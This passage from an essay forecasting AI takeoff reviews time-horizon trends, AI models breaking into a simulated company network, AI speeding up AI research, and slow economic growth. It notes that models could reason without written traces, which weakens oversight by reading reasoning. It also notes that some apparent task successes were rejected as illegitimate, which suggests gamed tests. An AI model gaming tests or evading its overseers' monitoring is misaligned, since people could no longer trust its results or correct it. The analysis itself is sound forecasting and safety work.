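Alexander attributes the bend to *test-time compute*, which means letting a model do more computation before it answers, usually by reasoning at length. One reviewer of Davidson's report had named written reasoning as a technique that effective compute couldn't capture and that might help bring AI quickly to human level. Written reasoning steepened the trend without producing a sudden jump.

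In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was a real possibility, because companies were greatly expanding the training that rewards models for correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. He reported progress only perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

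Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 4.9 hours, GPT-5.2 reached 5.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 in February 2026. The last increase is large for two models released so close together, but it is only one doubling. Davidson's threshold for a substantial discontinuity is ten years of earlier progress. At one doubling every seven months, that would be about 17 doublings, enough to go from a five-hour task to one that would fill several working lifetimes.

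Part of the acceleration could come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. If AI systems improved at a constant pace, their measured time horizon would therefore rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then slow down. The best systems passed 30 minutes towards the end of 2024, counting back from GPT-5 at the measured rates. Growth got faster after that, so the small difference in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes may explain some of the fast growth in 2024 but not the growth since.

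The human completion times used to measure task length are also uncertain, because some people failed the tasks and nobody finished others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the trend can still be smooth if such errors affect every model alike.

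Progress since the spring of 2026 is much harder to assess. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Metavert also notes that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The evidence for capability continuity is therefore strongest for work that a computer can check.

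One result does look like a break from trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra is therefore about three years ahead of their forecast, although it scored so high on the tests that the estimate is uncertain, and its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. A three-year jump is well short of Davidson's ten years, but it is unwelcome for anyone who supervises models by reading their reasoning.

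### How smooth progress can look sudden

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

That is a very large rise in thirteen months, but some systems scored in between, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at about 21% in Anthropic's own table. The index also doesn't register improvement in work that falls short of acceptable, since a nearly acceptable animation and a blank file both count as failures.

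The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported an even sharper change in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated company network that an AI tries to break into. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but both Astra models did in every run they completed, without human help. In these tests, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

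A simple calculation shows how gradual improvement could produce such a result. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, the AI must complete all of them, and it gets three tries at each. If every try is independent, the chance of taking over the network depends on how often a single try fails:

| Tries that fail | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 30% | 44% |
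| 20% | 79% |
| 10% | 97% |

The AI's success rate per try rises by ten percentage points from each row to the next. Yet a model that fails half its tries will almost never complete the attack, while one that fails a tenth of them nearly always will. If a developer releases models only at those two levels, outsiders will see the completion rate on the test jump from near zero to near 100%.

METR's results suggest that performance on a single task often jumps from failure to success. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average over many tasks rises smoothly because these jumps happen at different times. A single test range, however realistic, is only one task, so performance on it may not rise smoothly.

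This explanation shows only that the result is compatible with smooth progress. The proportion of steps each model completed would be better evidence, because it could reveal whether GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly succeeded. An easier test did give at least some warning when, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. But the pass-or-fail result is what matters to the owner of a real network, and a model beat the hard network about eight months after one beat the easy network.

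### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's 2020 model left out AI feedback, and Davidson's 2023 model relied on a guess about its strength. Some measurements now exist. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

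These figures concern separate tasks, and speeding up those tasks speeds up research as a whole by less. OpenAI warned in an earlier report, *Research acceleration*, in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks.

METR has tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the results:

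- Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
- Faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change.
- AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, by a tentative estimate.
- The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times with other companies' models included.

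A doubled pace is a stronger effect than Crox expected. In his central scenario, AI help barely changes the pace of progress in 2026 or 2027. The doubling fits Davidson's simplest formula better. That formula gives a speedup of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI does, so the pace doubles when AI does half the tasks. OpenAI's 46% would give a speedup of 1.85. This is close to the doubled pace, but probably by coincidence, since the 46% covers only tasks of a certain length at a different company.

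Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The remaining evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks, and people have interpreted its graph differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the points well. If that is right, the graph shows a small discontinuity as well as feedback.

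Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to how much faster individual researchers must be:

1. Progress comes from both training computation and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
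3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the speed-up may have to be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. By this calculation, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, whereas in Cotra's 2022 example it multiplied the pace by ten. The reader who doubted that example was largely right, though the feedback arrived sooner than most forecasters expected.

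If better choices of experiment could replace some of that computing power, the bottleneck would ease. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended research problems. Models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

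The models' advantage over experts in computational efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have continued to improve at the same pace. Both can be true because each further point takes more computation to gain. Suppose an expert scores 40 after 5 hours of computation, 50 after 10 and 55 after 40. A model that scores 50 in 10 hours is as efficient as the expert, while one that scores 55 in the same time is four times as efficient. The five points from 50 to 55 therefore represent a larger gain in efficiency than the ten from 40 to 50. AI's skill at research has accelerated if measured by the computation saved, but not if measured by points, and the computation saved is more relevant for forecasting takeoff.

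Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The doubled pace rules out the view that a fixed supply of computation makes extra labour almost useless, but computation could still become a bottleneck later. His views have shifted a lot towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards progress that then keeps accelerating by itself.

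### Output has barely moved

World output is growing at about the 3% a year that Cotra assumed in 2020, which is far too slow for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so AI would have to add over $1 trillion to annual output to raise growth by one percentage point.

Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Sixteen months earlier, AI's notable achievement in mathematics had been a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad.

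A theorem is a poor test of impact continuity, despite the striking contrast with 3% growth. Proving one adds almost nothing to economic output that month, and mathematicians had long derived results by assuming this one was true. A proof is also all or nothing, like the cyber range. Abilities that customers already pay for are a fairer test, though the result depends on how one measures ability.

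METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs don't. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. Between June and October 2026, the internal horizon also grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend.

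If Naam is right, economic effects may have roughly kept pace with the abilities that matter at work, while benchmark scores have risen faster than both. The comparison understates AI's usefulness in one respect, because it uses an 80% reliability threshold. A company can profit from an agent that fails half the time if checking its work costs little. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth paying for, since Udinmwen reports that some of them run up bills of $23,000 a day.

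Davidson's 2023 simulations, which leave out delays in adoption, offer another rough check. In them, median economic growth is nearly 9% a year five years before full automation. If full automation were coming in 2031, growth should be near that rate now, but it is much lower. So either full automation is further away, or delays in adoption are delaying AI's effect on growth. Inputs have also grown faster than in the simulations, which could make the early effects occur over fewer years.

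Smaller effects are easier to see inside the AI industry, where Davidson suggested in 2021 that an early sign might appear. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever. But the size of an offering reflects investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

Some of the strongest systems haven't reached customers, as Davidson warned could happen. METR's assessment, for example, included models that Anthropic was using but hadn't released. Hacking could also have large effects before world output changes. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the institute's network had a median cost of $168, and breaking into a real company at that price would do a great deal of damage without adding to world output.
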